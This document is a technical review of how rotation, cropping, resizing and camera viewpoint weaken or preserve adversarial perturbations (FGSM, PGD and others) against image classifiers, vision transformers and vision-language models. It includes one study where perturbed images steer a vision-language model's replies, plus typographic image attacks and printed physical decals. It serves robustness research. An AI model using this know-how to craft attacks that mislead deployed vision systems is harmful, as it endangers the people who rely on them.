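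| Places shifted | Entries that match | Effect on the score | Final score | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +5 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | −3 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 6 | +1 | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | 6 | +1 | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | 2 | −3 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 8 | +3 | 0 | 50% |

Shifts of six, seven, eight and nine places give the same results as shifts of four, three, two and one, respectively. None of the nine shifts pushes the score above zero. After a shift of one place, the perturbation makes the classifier more certain of the right answer than it was on the clean input. The effects of the unshifted perturbation and its nine shifted versions add up to zero because the weights in this example add up to zero.

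Holding the clean score at −3 is a simplification, because a strictly linear model's score can change when the object moves. If the ten inputs also move one place to the right, the same weights give a clean score of +1, and the classifier gets the unperturbed object wrong. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) proves that a linear classifier that gives every cyclic shift of an input the same label can use only the average of the input values. The best such classifier gives all its inputs equal weight, so it can tell a bright picture from a dark one but can't recognise a shape.

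That classifier also illustrates the invariance argument. Its weights are all equal, so FGSM changes every value by the same amount in the same direction. Shifting a uniform change does not alter it, so the attack still works after any shift.

Singla and colleagues also show that invariance can make a classifier easier to attack. They trained networks to tell a single white dot on a grey background from a black one. Changing the answer of a fully connected network, which has separate weights for every position, took an L2 change close to 1. For a shift-invariant convolutional network, it took a change of only about 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels. That is about 0.004 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. They found the same tendency in real data, where reducing a network's shift invariance made it more robust on small greyscale pictures.

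Deep networks can recognise shapes in many positions because they aren't linear overall. They can still be close to linear around each image, but with a different gradient at each one, so a fixed perturbation can match only some of those gradients.

### How much of the effect remains

Many ImageNet classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 values. If a rotation made the signs of the perturbation unrelated to the signs of the new gradient, the perturbation would work no better than a random pattern. Its effect would typically be 1/√150,528 of the original, or about 0.3%, so the attack could still work only if the original effect had been far larger than necessary. The remaining effect would also be as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

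Even small rotations move most pixels far enough to matter. When a picture turns by θ, a point at distance r from the centre moves by 2r sin(θ/2). In a 224 by 224 picture, the middle of an edge is 112 pixels from the centre, so a 1-degree turn moves it by about 2 pixels and a 15-degree turn by about 29. After the 1-degree turn, only points within about 29 pixels of the centre, about 5% of the picture, have moved by less than half a pixel. After the 15-degree turn, only points within about 2 pixels of the centre have moved that little.

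How much this displacement weakens the perturbation depends on how the gradient changes. A very small rotation barely changes the picture, so the gradient may stay nearly the same while the pattern shifts across it. The remaining effect then depends on how well the pattern overlaps with its rotated copy. Suppose the pattern is made of square blocks, each raising or lowering all its pixels together at random, and the gradient has the same blocks and stays in place. The geometry then determines the average share of the effect that remains.

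| Block size | After 1 degree | After 15 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 6.5% | less than 0.1% |
| 8 pixels | 77% | 2% |
| 20 pixels | 90% | 12% |

After a one-degree rotation, a pattern of unrelated pixels loses nearly all its correlation with the unrotated pattern, whereas one made of 20-pixel blocks loses only a tenth. Real gradients lie between these cases. Neighbouring pixels often have related slopes, because they belong to the same edge or patch of texture and pass through the same filters.

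The assumption that the gradient stays nearly the same also has limits. Xiang and colleagues rely on it to build an attack that withstands small movements, and they derive a bound on the error. They compare two averages over a set of transformations, one using the gradient at each transformed picture and the other using only the gradient at the original. The cosine of the angle between the two averages is at least

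1 − (c₁c₂)² / (2c₃²)

Here c₂ limits how far the transformations move the picture on average, in L2 distance between pixel values. The constant c₁ limits how quickly the gradient changes as the picture does, and c₃ is a minimum length for the two averages. If c₁c₂ is half of c₃, the cosine is at least 0.875, so the directions nearly agree. If c₁c₂ is 2.5 times c₃, the bound is about −2.1, which is uninformative because no cosine is below −1. Sotoudeh and Thakur found average gradient changes of more than 250% on the short line between a picture and its FGSM version, so a ratio that large is plausible. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that networks of rectified linear units don't strictly satisfy the smoothness condition, but they cite work suggesting that very large networks come close.

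*Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* describes an altered image of a dog that a classifier labelled "tennis ball" with 75.65% probability. Cropping a single row of pixels lowered this to 50.25%, and further cropping restored a dog label, "golden retriever". Raising the exposure by 50% changes pixel values substantially without moving the pixels, and the classifier still chose "tennis ball", with 76.42% probability. Doubling the exposure removed the tennis ball label. This single targeted example is weak evidence of how often such failures occur, but it is consistent with the idea that shifting a perturbation's pixels weakens it.

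### What interpolation removes

Rotation moves the pattern and usually blurs it too. A pixel of the rotated picture tends to fall between four pixels of the original. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, averages these four and gives the nearer ones more weight. If the new pixel lies a fraction a of the way across and b of the way down, the four weights are (1 − a)(1 − b), a(1 − b), (1 − a)b and ab.

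In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are mostly similar, so averaging them changes little. An FGSM pattern, however, may switch between +ε and −ε from one pixel to the next. The interpolated value at the midpoint of four pixels is their average. Four independent signs can combine in sixteen ways. In six of these the changes cancel, in eight they average to a change of size ε/2, and in two they keep the full size ε. The root mean square size of the pattern typically falls to half at such points and to about two thirds over the whole picture. A checkerboard of single-pixel squares vanishes at the midpoints.

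Rotation reduces a perturbation's alignment with the gradient faster than it reduces the perturbation's size. At a point midway between four pixels, each original pixel contributes a quarter of the new value, so if the pattern's pixels are unrelated, its inner product with an unchanged gradient falls to about 25%. A shift of a third of a pixel in one direction removes about a third of such a pattern's effect, which is enough to defeat an attack that barely succeeded. This helps explain how enlarging OpenAI's altered cat photograph by a factor of 1.002 could restore the correct label.

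These losses depend on the software's interpolation method. Kamath and colleagues used nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest pixel, so each surviving change keeps its full size but still moves. A turn of exactly 90 degrees needs no interpolation because it only reorders the pixels on the same grid.

### Testing the explanation with crops

Luo and colleagues tested this explanation in 2015 using what they called foveations. A foveation selects one region of a picture, discards the rest and resizes the region to fit the network, which changes the position and scale of whatever is in it. Their argument has two hypotheses. The first is that a network is close to linear for small changes to an object it recognises. If w stands for the weights of this local linear classifier, the score after a foveation T splits into two terms:

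w · T(x) + w · T(δ)

The second hypothesis is that a network tolerates changes in the scale and position of an object but not of a perturbation. The suggested reason is that the network learns this tolerance from training images that show objects in many positions and sizes, and perturbations look too unlike objects for the tolerance to extend to them. If the hypothesis is right, the foveation should weaken the second term and leave the first about as strong as before.

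They tested three networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. For each picture, they found the direction of an FGSM perturbation, then searched along it for the smallest size that pushed the true category out of the top five. They then cropped the perturbed picture to a hand-drawn box around the object. In a separate test, they used a perturbation of 5.3 levels for every picture. The table shows top-5 accuracy.

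| Network | Clean pictures | Smallest perturbation | Same, after the crop | 5.3 levels | Same, after the crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4% | 0.0% | 72.1% | 8.6% | 52.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4% | 0.1% | 72.9% | 17.9% | 61.3% |
| VGG | 85.4% | 0.1% | 68.6% | 12.4% | 48.7% |

With the smallest perturbations, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 70%. Across all the foveations tested, accuracy ranged from 64% to 78% for FGSM and was always above 70% for the slower search of Szegedy and colleagues. But these perturbations were only just large enough to work, so almost any loss of alignment would have made them fail. The results for 5.3 levels better show what happens when an attacker has a fixed perturbation budget. The crop still recovered 36 to 44 percentage points, but accuracy stayed well below that on clean pictures.

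Cropping also removes background clutter, which could improve accuracy without affecting the perturbation. Luo and colleagues tested this possibility and found that cropping clean pictures improved accuracy by only about 2 to 6 percentage points. They also computed new perturbations for pictures already cropped to the object, then moved the crop slightly so that 12% of it was background. Accuracy rose from below 1% to between 64% and 73%, even though the move added clutter. When they compared scores directly, the foveations changed the perturbation's contribution more than they changed the clean picture's score, as the second hypothesis predicts.

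They also measured how much larger a perturbation had to be to fool the network after the foveation. For FGSM, their text gives a factor of 5 to 8, while their table has slightly lower figures, about 5.0 to 6.3 after a crop to the object and 3.0 to 5.6 after a shift. If the response is linear and the clean object is equally easy to recognise before and after, the table's figures mean that roughly 16% to 20% of the original effect remained after the crop and 18% to 34% after the shifts. These are rough estimates, but they are at least fifty times the 0.3% that would remain if movement had made the perturbation unrelated to the gradient.

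Luo and colleagues tested crops, shifts and changes of scale, but not rotations. Their account of the perturbation should still apply, since rotation also moves each pixel's change away from the position whose gradient the attacker used to choose it. Their assumption that the network will still recognise the object is less secure. Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, which helps them recognise a shifted object, but ordinary filters don't rotate with the object. At large angles, the network's response to the object (the first term) may weaken along with its response to the perturbation (the second).

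Large perturbations can also do damage that has little to do with alignment, since they begin to cover up the object, as Luo and colleagues note. Xiang and colleagues built FGSM perturbations on Inception v3 with a budget of 16 levels and tested them on Inception v4. They counted only pictures that the network classified correctly after the same rotation without a perturbation. The success rate rose from 35.6% for upright pictures to about 66% at 30 degrees. Rotation can hardly have improved the perturbation's alignment. More likely, a rotated object is harder to recognise, so any strong pattern does more harm. Some attacks may survive rotation on the original network for the same reason.

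### Fine and coarse perturbations

Coarse patterns survive movement better than fine ones, so the effect of rotation on a perturbation depends on how coarse it is. Any pattern is a sum of waves, and the finer waves, which repeat over a shorter distance, have a higher frequency. If a wave repeats every λ pixels and moves by d pixels along its own direction, its inner product with the original wave becomes cos(2πd/λ) times the starting value. After a movement of 2 pixels, the inner product is 95% of its starting value for a wave that repeats every 40 pixels and zero for one that repeats every 8. A wave that repeats every 4 pixels is reversed, so a part of the perturbation that raised the loss now lowers it.

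Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that perturbations made for ordinarily trained networks contain more high frequencies than natural pictures do. When they added single waves of a fixed strength to pictures, ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. They also trained ImageNet networks on pictures containing only fine detail that people can barely see, and accuracy still exceeded 50%. This may explain the sensitivity, since networks learn to use detail that helps to identify objects, and an attacker can then exploit it.

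Yin and colleagues report that perturbations for adversarially trained networks are coarser, meaning more concentrated in the low frequencies. If perturbations fail under rotation mainly because they are displaced, those made for adversarially trained networks should survive rotation better, although they are harder to find.

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues against treating all adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise. It traces that belief to the fact that people can't see the perturbations and to the some success that early defences such as blurring and JPEG compression had. Neither observation proves that the perturbations are high-frequency. Researchers can't easily run the opposite test, removing low frequencies, because that also removes much of what identifies the object. The paper concludes that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations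 depend on the dataset and are not high or low in general.

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) examined FGSM and PGD on four networks and three datasets, including ImageNet. It used wavelets, which split a picture into a coarse version and several layers of detail, then split the coarse version again. Clean and perturbed pictures differed most in the finer parts of the coarse version, which places much of the perturbation at a scale between single pixels and whole objects. The measure compares the perturbation with what the picture already contains at each scale, so it doesn't directly show where most of the perturbation's energy lies. No choice of wavelet completely separated the perturbation from the picture.

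A perturbation with much of its strength at intermediate scales would lose part of its effect at 1 degree of rotation and most of it by 15 degrees. This is consistent with the 16% to 34% that remained after Luo's crops and shifts, which moved pixels many places. None of these frequency studies measured how well perturbations at different scales survive rotation, so the link is an inference from the geometry.

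### Networks built to handle rotation

Some networks are designed to handle rotation, so they allow a closer look at the invariance argument. A network is rotation-equivariant if rotating the input transforms its feature maps in a predictable way. One common type applies each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. If the final layers combine the four sets of responses in a way that ignores orientation, the class scores are invariant to quarter turns.

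Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, give the rule for how the gradient of an equivariant network changes when the input turns. When the scores themselves are invariant, the rule says that the gradient turns with the picture: g(Tx) = T g(x). A quarter turn only reorders the pixels, so it preserves inner products, and therefore

g(Tx) · Tδ = T g(x) · Tδ = g(x) · δ

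If a network's output doesn't change when an image is rotated by a quarter turn, the perturbation keeps its full effect under that rotation. Running FGSM on the rotated image gives the same perturbation as running it on the upright image and rotating the result. An adversarial example that fools the network in one orientation therefore also fools it in the other three.

Wang and colleagues use the same mathematics to argue that equivariance protects a network. They prove that the gradient has the same length in every orientation the network handles, and conclude that the network is equally robust in all of them. But the gradient could be long in every orientation, so the theorem doesn't show that the network is hard to fool in any of them.

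Their experiments do show some protection. With no adversarial training and a small perturbation budget of 0.01, a ten-layer network of only equivariant layers classified 73.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under FGSM and 65.0% under PGD. Most of their other networks had an equivariant branch alongside an ordinary one, so the exact argument doesn't apply to them, and their results were mixed. A network with branches for rotation and scale was the most robust on standard CIFAR-10. But on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted versions of the pictures, its average accuracy at the same budget was 2.95%, compared with 7.28% for an ordinary network and 13.59% for a network with only the rotation branch.

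Dumont and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion in 2018. They tested three types of rotation-equivariant network against FGSM and DeepFool, an iterative attack that looks for a very small perturbation. Both attacks fooled the networks completely in almost every case, and equivariance added no significant robustness. It did help against rotation itself. On CIFAR-10, rotations of up to 10 degrees fooled an ordinary network in 77.9% of trials and an equivariant one with the same number of parameters in 52.1%. They don't state the budget they used for FGSM, so they could have missed a small advantage at very low budgets, like the one Wang and colleagues report.

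Kamath and colleagues found that networks that tolerate rotation better can be less robust to perturbations. When they trained ordinary and equivariant networks on pictures turned by larger random angles, the networks' answers became more consistent under rotation, but the networks became more vulnerable to PGD. Conversely, adversarial training with larger perturbation budgets made networks less tolerant of rotation. Adding random turns of up to 180 degrees to the adversarial training of VGG16 raised its accuracy on turned pictures from 33.1% to 53.7% but lowered its accuracy under PGD from 44.9% to 32.8%. When they trained the network on turned pictures first and then gradually increased the angles and the budget, its accuracy was 63.0% on turned pictures and 37.2% under PGD.

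*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, in a simplified model, resisting small changes to pixel values unavoidably conflicts with resisting shifts. In the model, one input is strongly linked to the label and many others are weakly linked to it. A classifier that relies on the strong input resists small changes to the values, but a shift can hide that input among the others. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, it could be in any of 49 places. A classifier that ignores those places and adds up the weak inputs withstands the shift, but it is vulnerable to FGSM, whose tiny changes to each input add up too. Real pictures have more structure than this model, so the proof shows how a conflict can arise, but not that every network must face it.

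The main experiments of Wang, Dumont and Kamath and their colleagues all measure attacks and rotations separately, so they don't show how often rotating a finished adversarial example for an equivariant network restores the correct label. For exact quarter turns and a fully invariant network, the proof already shows that the destruction rate is zero. At other angles, interpolation changes the picture before the network receives it. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) finds that these interpolation effects play a crucial part in rotation-invariant image classification. It also points out that no amount of training on rotated pictures can guarantee invariance. An ordinary network trained this way may classify every rotated photograph in its test set correctly and still treat a rotated perturbation quite differently from an upright one.

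## Measured attack success on rotated digital images

Rotation makes a perturbation match the gradient less closely, but the attack still works if enough of the perturbation's effect remains. In detailed measurements that Xiang and colleagues published in 2021, FGSM perturbations fooled Inception v3 on 79.9% of upright pictures and on 70% to 73% of pictures rotated by 15 or 30 degrees. Two smaller studies reported that rotation removed almost all of the effect, but both used targeted attacks and gave results for very few pictures.

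### Success rates by angle

The 1,000 test pictures show ImageNet categories and came from an attack contest at the 2017 NeurIPS conference. For each picture, Xiang and colleagues computed an untargeted perturbation using Inception v3, with a budget of 16 levels out of 255. They tested FGSM and three iterative attacks of ten steps each: PGD, the momentum method of Dong and colleagues, and the diverse input method, which randomly resizes and pads the picture before most of its gradient calculations. The table shows success rates against Inception v3.

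| Attack | −30° | −15° | 0° | 15° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.6% | 71.3% | 79.9% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| PGD | 60.0% | 75.2% | 100% | 73.1% | 56.8% |
| Momentum | 84.2% | 92.4% | 100% | 91.1% | 83.1% |
| Diverse input | 94.9% | 97.3% | 100% | 97.7% | 94.6% |

Rotation reduced FGSM's success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, and PGD's by about 26 points at 15 degrees and about 42 at 30 degrees. PGD was 20 points ahead of FGSM on upright pictures but 13 or 14 points behind at 30 degrees. With about 1,000 pictures, chance could move each figure by about 3 points, so the small differences between FGSM's results at 15 and 30 degrees mean little.

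Resizing the pictures as well had mixed effects. For pictures rotated by 30 degrees and shifted by 20 pixels in each direction, FGSM succeeded on 71.7% at the original size, 72.0% at half size and 56.3% at 1.5 times the original size. The corresponding rates for PGD were 58.4%, 38.7% and 41.7%.

### What the success rate counts

Let A(Xₖ) be the perturbed version of picture Xₖ, and T the rotation. In the notation used for the destruction rate, the success rate in the table is probably

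Σₖ C(T(Xₖ), yₖ) · [1 − C(T(A(Xₖ)), yₖ)] / Σₖ C(T(Xₖ), yₖ)

The attack success rate covers only pictures that the classifier labels correctly when they are rotated but not perturbed. It is the fraction of those pictures that the classifier mislabels when they are both perturbed and rotated. This excludes pictures that the classifier gets wrong because of rotation alone.

The "probably" is there because the printed formula has A(T(Xₖ)) where this one has T(A(Xₖ)). Taken literally, the printed formula means Xiang and colleagues rotated each clean picture and then computed a new perturbation for it, which would not test whether a perturbation survives rotation. But they describe transforming finished adversarial examples, and the PGD results fit that description. A new PGD attack on each rotated picture should succeed almost every time, as it did on the upright ones, yet PGD's success rate fell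 below 61% at 30 degrees. The FGSM results alone wouldn't show which order they used, because a new FGSM attack on rotated pictures might also succeed about 70% of the time.

The destruction rate is the share of an attack's upright successes that rotation undoes. Success rates alone don't determine it, because rotation can also make the attack work on pictures where it had failed. Out of 100 pictures, FGSM fooled the classifier on about 80 upright and about 72 after a 30-degree rotation. If all 72 were among the original 80, rotation undid 8 successes, a destruction rate of 10%. If the 72 included all 20 pictures where the attack had failed upright, only 52 of the original 80 remained fooled, and the destruction rate was 35%. PGD fooled the classifier on every upright picture, so its destruction rate at 30 degrees was about 42%. These estimates assume that roughly the same pictures count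 at every angle. Even at the upper end of its range, FGSM lost a smaller share of its successes at 30 degrees than PGD did.

### Two reports of near-total failure

In *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018) show an adversarial picture of a dog that a classifier labelled "tennis ball" until it was rotated by one degree. They conclude that adversarial images in general stop working after a one-degree rotation in either direction, but they show only this picture and give no sample size or success rate.

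They built the attack on ResNet-50 and aimed it at the label "tennis ball". They used several attack methods and don't say which one produced the picture, though "tennis ball" was the target they set for FGSM. Their FGSM budget was 0.3, but they don't give its pixel scale. This would be a large, visible change of about 77 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but too small for an ordinary image file to record if they run from 0 to 255.

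The picture was also fairly easy to disturb, since ResNet-50 gave the clean version only a 58.70% probability of being a Labrador retriever. VGG16, a different network, labelled the altered picture "golden retriever" even without rotation, so the perturbation's effect depended closely on the network as well as on the position of the pixels.

Thang and Matsui (2019), in *Image Transformation can make Neural Networks more robust against Adversarial Examples*, tested handwritten digits from MNIST on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. They perturbed ten images of a 1 so that the network would classify them as 8s, and ten images of a 6 so that it would classify them as 9s. They call the attack FGSM, but they ran it for 20 iterations with a step size of 0.01, so it was a targeted iterative attack. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so the attack could change a pixel by up to 0.2, or 51 levels out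 of 255.

They then tried rotations of up to 90 degrees and reported the best angle for each picture. For the ten 1s, the best angles ranged from 10 to 38 degrees. Nine of the ten regained a probability of at least 90% for the correct digit, but the tenth reached only 48.7%. Choosing the best angle requires knowing the correct digit. It also gives rotation many chances to succeed, whereas Xiang and colleagues fixed their angles in advance. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* describes the opposite search, for a rotation and shift that make the classifier get a clean picture wrong. Either search gives more extreme results than the average over angles.

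| | Xiang and colleagues | Gurbaxani and Mishra | Thang and Matsui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 1,000 | One shown | 20 |
| Model | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | LeNet-5 |
| Attack | One-step FGSM and three iterative attacks | Probably FGSM | 20 small steps |
| Goal | Any wrong label | "Tennis ball" | 1 to 8, 6 to 9 |
| Budget | 16/255 | 0.3, scale not given | Up to 51/255 |
| Rotation | 15 and 30 degrees | 1 degree | Best angle up to 90 degrees |

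### Why the results differ

The attacker's goal accounts for part of the difference, since an untargeted attack doesn't need to keep the wrong label it first produced. When Gurbaxani and Mishra cropped or brightened their dog picture, the label changed to "golden retriever", which they treated as a return to the original class. The dog is a Labrador, so the measure used by Xiang and colleagues would count both cases as successful attacks. Rotating the picture by one degree restored the label "Labrador retriever", so the attack failed under either measure.

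Targeted attacks are also harder to carry out in the first place. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) ran an iterative version of FGSM against four vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and a budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels. With no target, the attack made the models misdescribe at least 93% of the pictures. When the attack had to make a model describe a different, randomly chosen picture, it succeeded 2% to 41% of the time. They didn't test rotation, but their results show how much a success rate can depend on the goal alone.

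The number of steps also matters. The Inception v3 results show this most clearly because every attack there had the same goal, budget and pictures. PGD's repeated steps fit the perturbation to one picture in one position more closely than FGSM's single step does. This close fit gives PGD its advantage on upright pictures, but rotation disrupts the fit. PGD can also move a pixel value up in one step and down in the next, so some of its changes end up smaller than FGSM's full 16 levels.

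Taking many steps doesn't always make an attack fragile, however. At 30 degrees, two iterative attacks, the momentum method and the diverse input method, lost about 16 points and only about 5, respectively. The momentum method averages gradients from several steps, and the diverse input method computes its gradients on resized and shifted copies. Fragility seems to depend on how narrowly the attack fits the original arrangement of pixels.

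Some attacks also stop as soon as they have changed the label, which leaves the picture only slightly past the boundary between labels. The Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, searches for a very small perturbation that works. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that when random noise was added to pictures altered by this attack, the correct label returned long before the noise was strong enough to make the classifier's answers random. The paper also found that noise restored the correct label for fewer targeted examples than untargeted ones, because a targeted attack lowers the loss for its chosen label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives that label, but it may push the picture further past the boundary.

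An attack can still fail under rotation when the model is highly confident in the wrong label and the budget is large. LeNet-5 classified the altered 1s as 8s with 96% to 98% confidence, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 51 levels, yet rotation restored the correct label for most of the digits. None of the three rotation studies varied the budget while keeping the attack, model and angle the same, so their results don't show how much the budget matters.

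### Errors that rotation causes by itself

Xiang and colleagues leave out pictures that the classifier gets wrong after rotation alone, but they keep those that it gets right with less confidence. If a two-category classifier gives the correct label a 90% probability for an upright picture and 55% for the rotated one, the log odds fall from 2.2 to 0.2. A perturbation then needs only about a tenth as much effect to change the answer, so an attack could lose most of its alignment and still succeed.

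The results on other networks suggest that something like this happened. FGSM perturbations built on Inception v3 succeeded more often against Inception v4 as the rotation angle increased. Their success rate against an adversarially trained network also rose, from 12.1% upright to about 35% at 15 degrees and 40% at 30 degrees.

The table shows each attack's success rate on Inception v3 minus its rate on Inception v4, in percentage points, averaged over left and right rotations. This difference is a rough measure of how much the attack gains from matching Inception v3's gradient.

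| Attack | 0° | 15° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44 | 13 | 6 |
| PGD | 75 | 43 | 21 |
| Momentum | 50 | 27 | 14 |
| Diverse input | 25 | 18 | 12 |

By this measure, FGSM kept only about a seventh of its advantage at 30 degrees, while PGD kept more than a quarter. FGSM's overall success rate fell less because the damage it does to any network grew as this advantage shrank. The measure is crude, since the two networks may tolerate rotation differently and a success rate can't rise above 100%. Even so, it suggests that the modest fall from 80% to about 72% is weak evidence that FGSM perturbations keep their alignment.

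*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (Wan, Deng and Wang, 2025) shows how far rotation can inflate success rates. The study used the same kind of contest pictures and the same budget of 16 levels, but tested only iterative attacks, on networks that the attacker had not used. Transposing each clean picture, which is equivalent to reflecting it and turning it 90 degrees, raised the error rates of seven classifiers from 0%–8% to 43%–55%.

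Wan and colleagues count these errors as successes for the attack. In one test against a defended network, transposing the altered pictures raised the success rate from 6.2% to 56.0%, but the network also misclassified 46.2% of the transposed clean pictures. Among pictures that the network classified correctly without a perturbation, the success rate rose only from about 4% to about 18%, assuming that the perturbation corrected none of the other errors.

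They also found that a one-degree rotation increased success on unseen networks by 6.5 percentage points on average, the opposite of what happened to the dog picture. Many of the largest gains, including the maximum of 26.5 points, were on networks defended by adversarial training. On ordinary networks, the same rotation sometimes reduced success slightly. They don't report how often a one-degree rotation alone caused errors, so the cause of the gain is unclear. When they rotated images through a full circle in steps of 10 degrees, success tended to be highest between 210 and 240 degrees, where the object is closer to upside down than upright and a clean picture is probably hard to recognise too.

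A better control would be to add or subtract 16 levels at random at every pixel value, rotate the pictures, and compare their error rate with that for rotated FGSM pictures. The difference would show how much of the attack's effect still depended on the gradient. None of these rotation studies included that comparison.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for linear classifiers, the advantage of adversarial perturbations over random noise grows with the square root of the number of input values, as in the earlier comparison with FGSM. If the same scaling held for Inception v3, random noise of 16 levels would typically have about the same effect as an FGSM step of 0.03 levels. The noise would change the label only if the rotated picture was already very close to a boundary.

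If deep networks behaved the same way, random noise could hardly explain a success rate of 66% on Inception v4. The perturbation would have to contain patterns that mislead both networks, even after rotation. But a budget of 16 levels is large enough for the linear approximation to be poor, so the theorem can't replace the missing experiment.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

No one appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that measures the success of one-step FGSM at different rotation angles. The results for Inception v3, ResNet-50 and LeNet-5 are for older convolutional networks. Research on newer models covers iterative attacks, clean images and other kinds of manipulation.

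*Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It altered pictures so that a vision-language model would give a reply chosen by the attacker, such as a refusal to help. Rotating the pictures reduced PGD's success rate from 80% to 70% and the momentum method's from 83% to 67%. Adding random noise or compressing the picture as a JPEG lowered PGD's rate to about 72%, so rotation weakened PGD only slightly more. Most of these targeted attacks still worked after rotation, unlike the one on the dog picture. The study gives only an overall figure for rotation, so it doesn't show how the success rate changes with the angle.

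Changing the question affected the attack's success far more than rotating the image did. PGD's 80% success rate was for the question the attacker had used to build the perturbation. With a question unrelated to the picture, the rate was about 1% even without rotation.

Rotation tests on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, also suggest a loss of alignment. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) attacked a vision transformer version of CLIP using PGD with a budget of 4/255, which reduced average accuracy across 13 datasets from 62.6% to 0.1%. They then flipped the pictures and rotated them by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions. These changes moved CLIP's internal representation of an attacked picture in similar directions, but moved that of a clean picture in scattered directions. A separate method that combined predictions from nine altered views restored average accuracy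 to only 8.6%. Neither result gives the attack's success rate at a particular angle.

Newer models also make more mistakes on clean rotated pictures, so a test of FGSM on them would still need those pictures as a control. *What DINO saw* (2026) examined DINOv2, a vision transformer, by training a simple classifier to outline objects from the model's internal features. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.456, where 1 is a perfect outline, even though the experimenters rotated the features back before passing them to the classifier.

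*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) reports success rates by angle for four vision-language models, but the attack it tests is misleading text placed in pictures. The success rate on a Mistral model fell from 74.5% to 37.7% at 30 degrees and 39.9% at 90 degrees. At the same angles, the rate on Qwen3-VL fell from 43.4% to 24.9% and 18.2%, while the rate on GPT-4o changed little, from 6.0% to 6.1% and 4.8%. This attack works only if the model can read the words, so the drops come from the difficulty of reading rotated text and don't show how rotation would affect a gradient-based perturbation.

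## What changes when a camera views the object from another angle

Moving a camera around an object can shift, squeeze or shrink a perturbation, or hide part of it. Kurakin and colleagues printed FGSM perturbations in 2016 and found that large ones mostly survived being photographed. A year later, Lu and colleagues targeted a detector with even larger printed perturbations, which barely affected it. The camera's position explains only part of the difference, because Kurakin's team corrected the perspective of their photographs and Lu's team tested a different kind of model.

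### Turning and shrinking a flat print

Suppose the centre of a print is at distance D from a camera, and the print turns by an angle φ about its vertical centre line. In a simple pinhole camera, a point on the print u to the side of the centre and v above it appears at

X = f · u cos φ / (D + u sin φ)

Y = f · v / (D + u sin φ)

where f is the focal length. The cosine narrows the print, and the denominator makes its far side smaller than its near side. A stop sign 75 cm wide, 3 metres away and turned by 60 degrees, appears about half as wide as it does face on. Its near edge is 24% taller than its far edge, and details at the near edge are about 1.5 times as wide as those at the far edge.

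Even a small turn displaces the perturbation. At 15 degrees, a print that filled 224 pixel columns loses only about 8, but its left and right edges each move inwards by about 4 pixels. This shift is enough to misalign a fine pattern with the gradient. Software can undo the shift by stretching the picture back into shape if it can find the print's corners.

When the camera is 60 degrees from head-on, the image's 224 columns fall on about 112 sensor columns, so neighbouring columns of the perturbation merge in pairs. Software can't recover the detail this loses. If neighbouring signs in an FGSM pattern are unrelated, half of the pairs cancel, and the pattern's root mean square size falls to about 71% of its original value.

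When the camera is three times as far away, the print appears a third as wide and a third as tall, so each pixel averages about nine of the former ones. If the perturbation is positive or negative at random from pixel to pixel, this averaging reduces its amplitude to a third. A pattern made of 20-pixel blocks loses much less, because each block is still almost 7 pixels wide. The outline and lettering of a stop sign are coarser still, so the sign can remain easy to recognise after a fine perturbation has disappeared.

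Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give a formula for this loss. They designed patterns for vehicle roofs, to mislead a camera flying overhead. If a decal has R printed elements along a side of s metres, and each image pixel covers g metres of the scene, then the number of elements that fall within one pixel, along one direction, is

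ρ = Rg / s

For a 2-metre decal with 256 elements per side and pixels that each cover 5.6 cm, ρ is 7.17. The decal is about 36 pixels wide in the image, and the sensor averages away detail smaller than a pixel. Shrestha and colleagues blur the pattern by a matching amount while they optimise it, so the attack can't depend on detail the camera can't resolve.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, found that their first patterns for stop signs, which were pixelated, worked less well as the camera moved away. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels produced smoother patterns that worked from further away. These still failed in poor light, at long distances and at sharp angles, when the camera could record little more than the sign's shape, colour and lettering.

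### Surfaces outside the original view

FGSM computes one change for each pixel value in one picture, so it specifies no change for a surface that the picture doesn't show. From far enough away, half of a mug's side is visible. If the camera moves 60 degrees around the mug, a third of the visible surface is new, and this unperturbed part fills a quarter of the mug's width in the image. The part that faced the camera directly now appears half as wide. After 90 degrees, half of the visible surface is new, and after 180 degrees all of it is.

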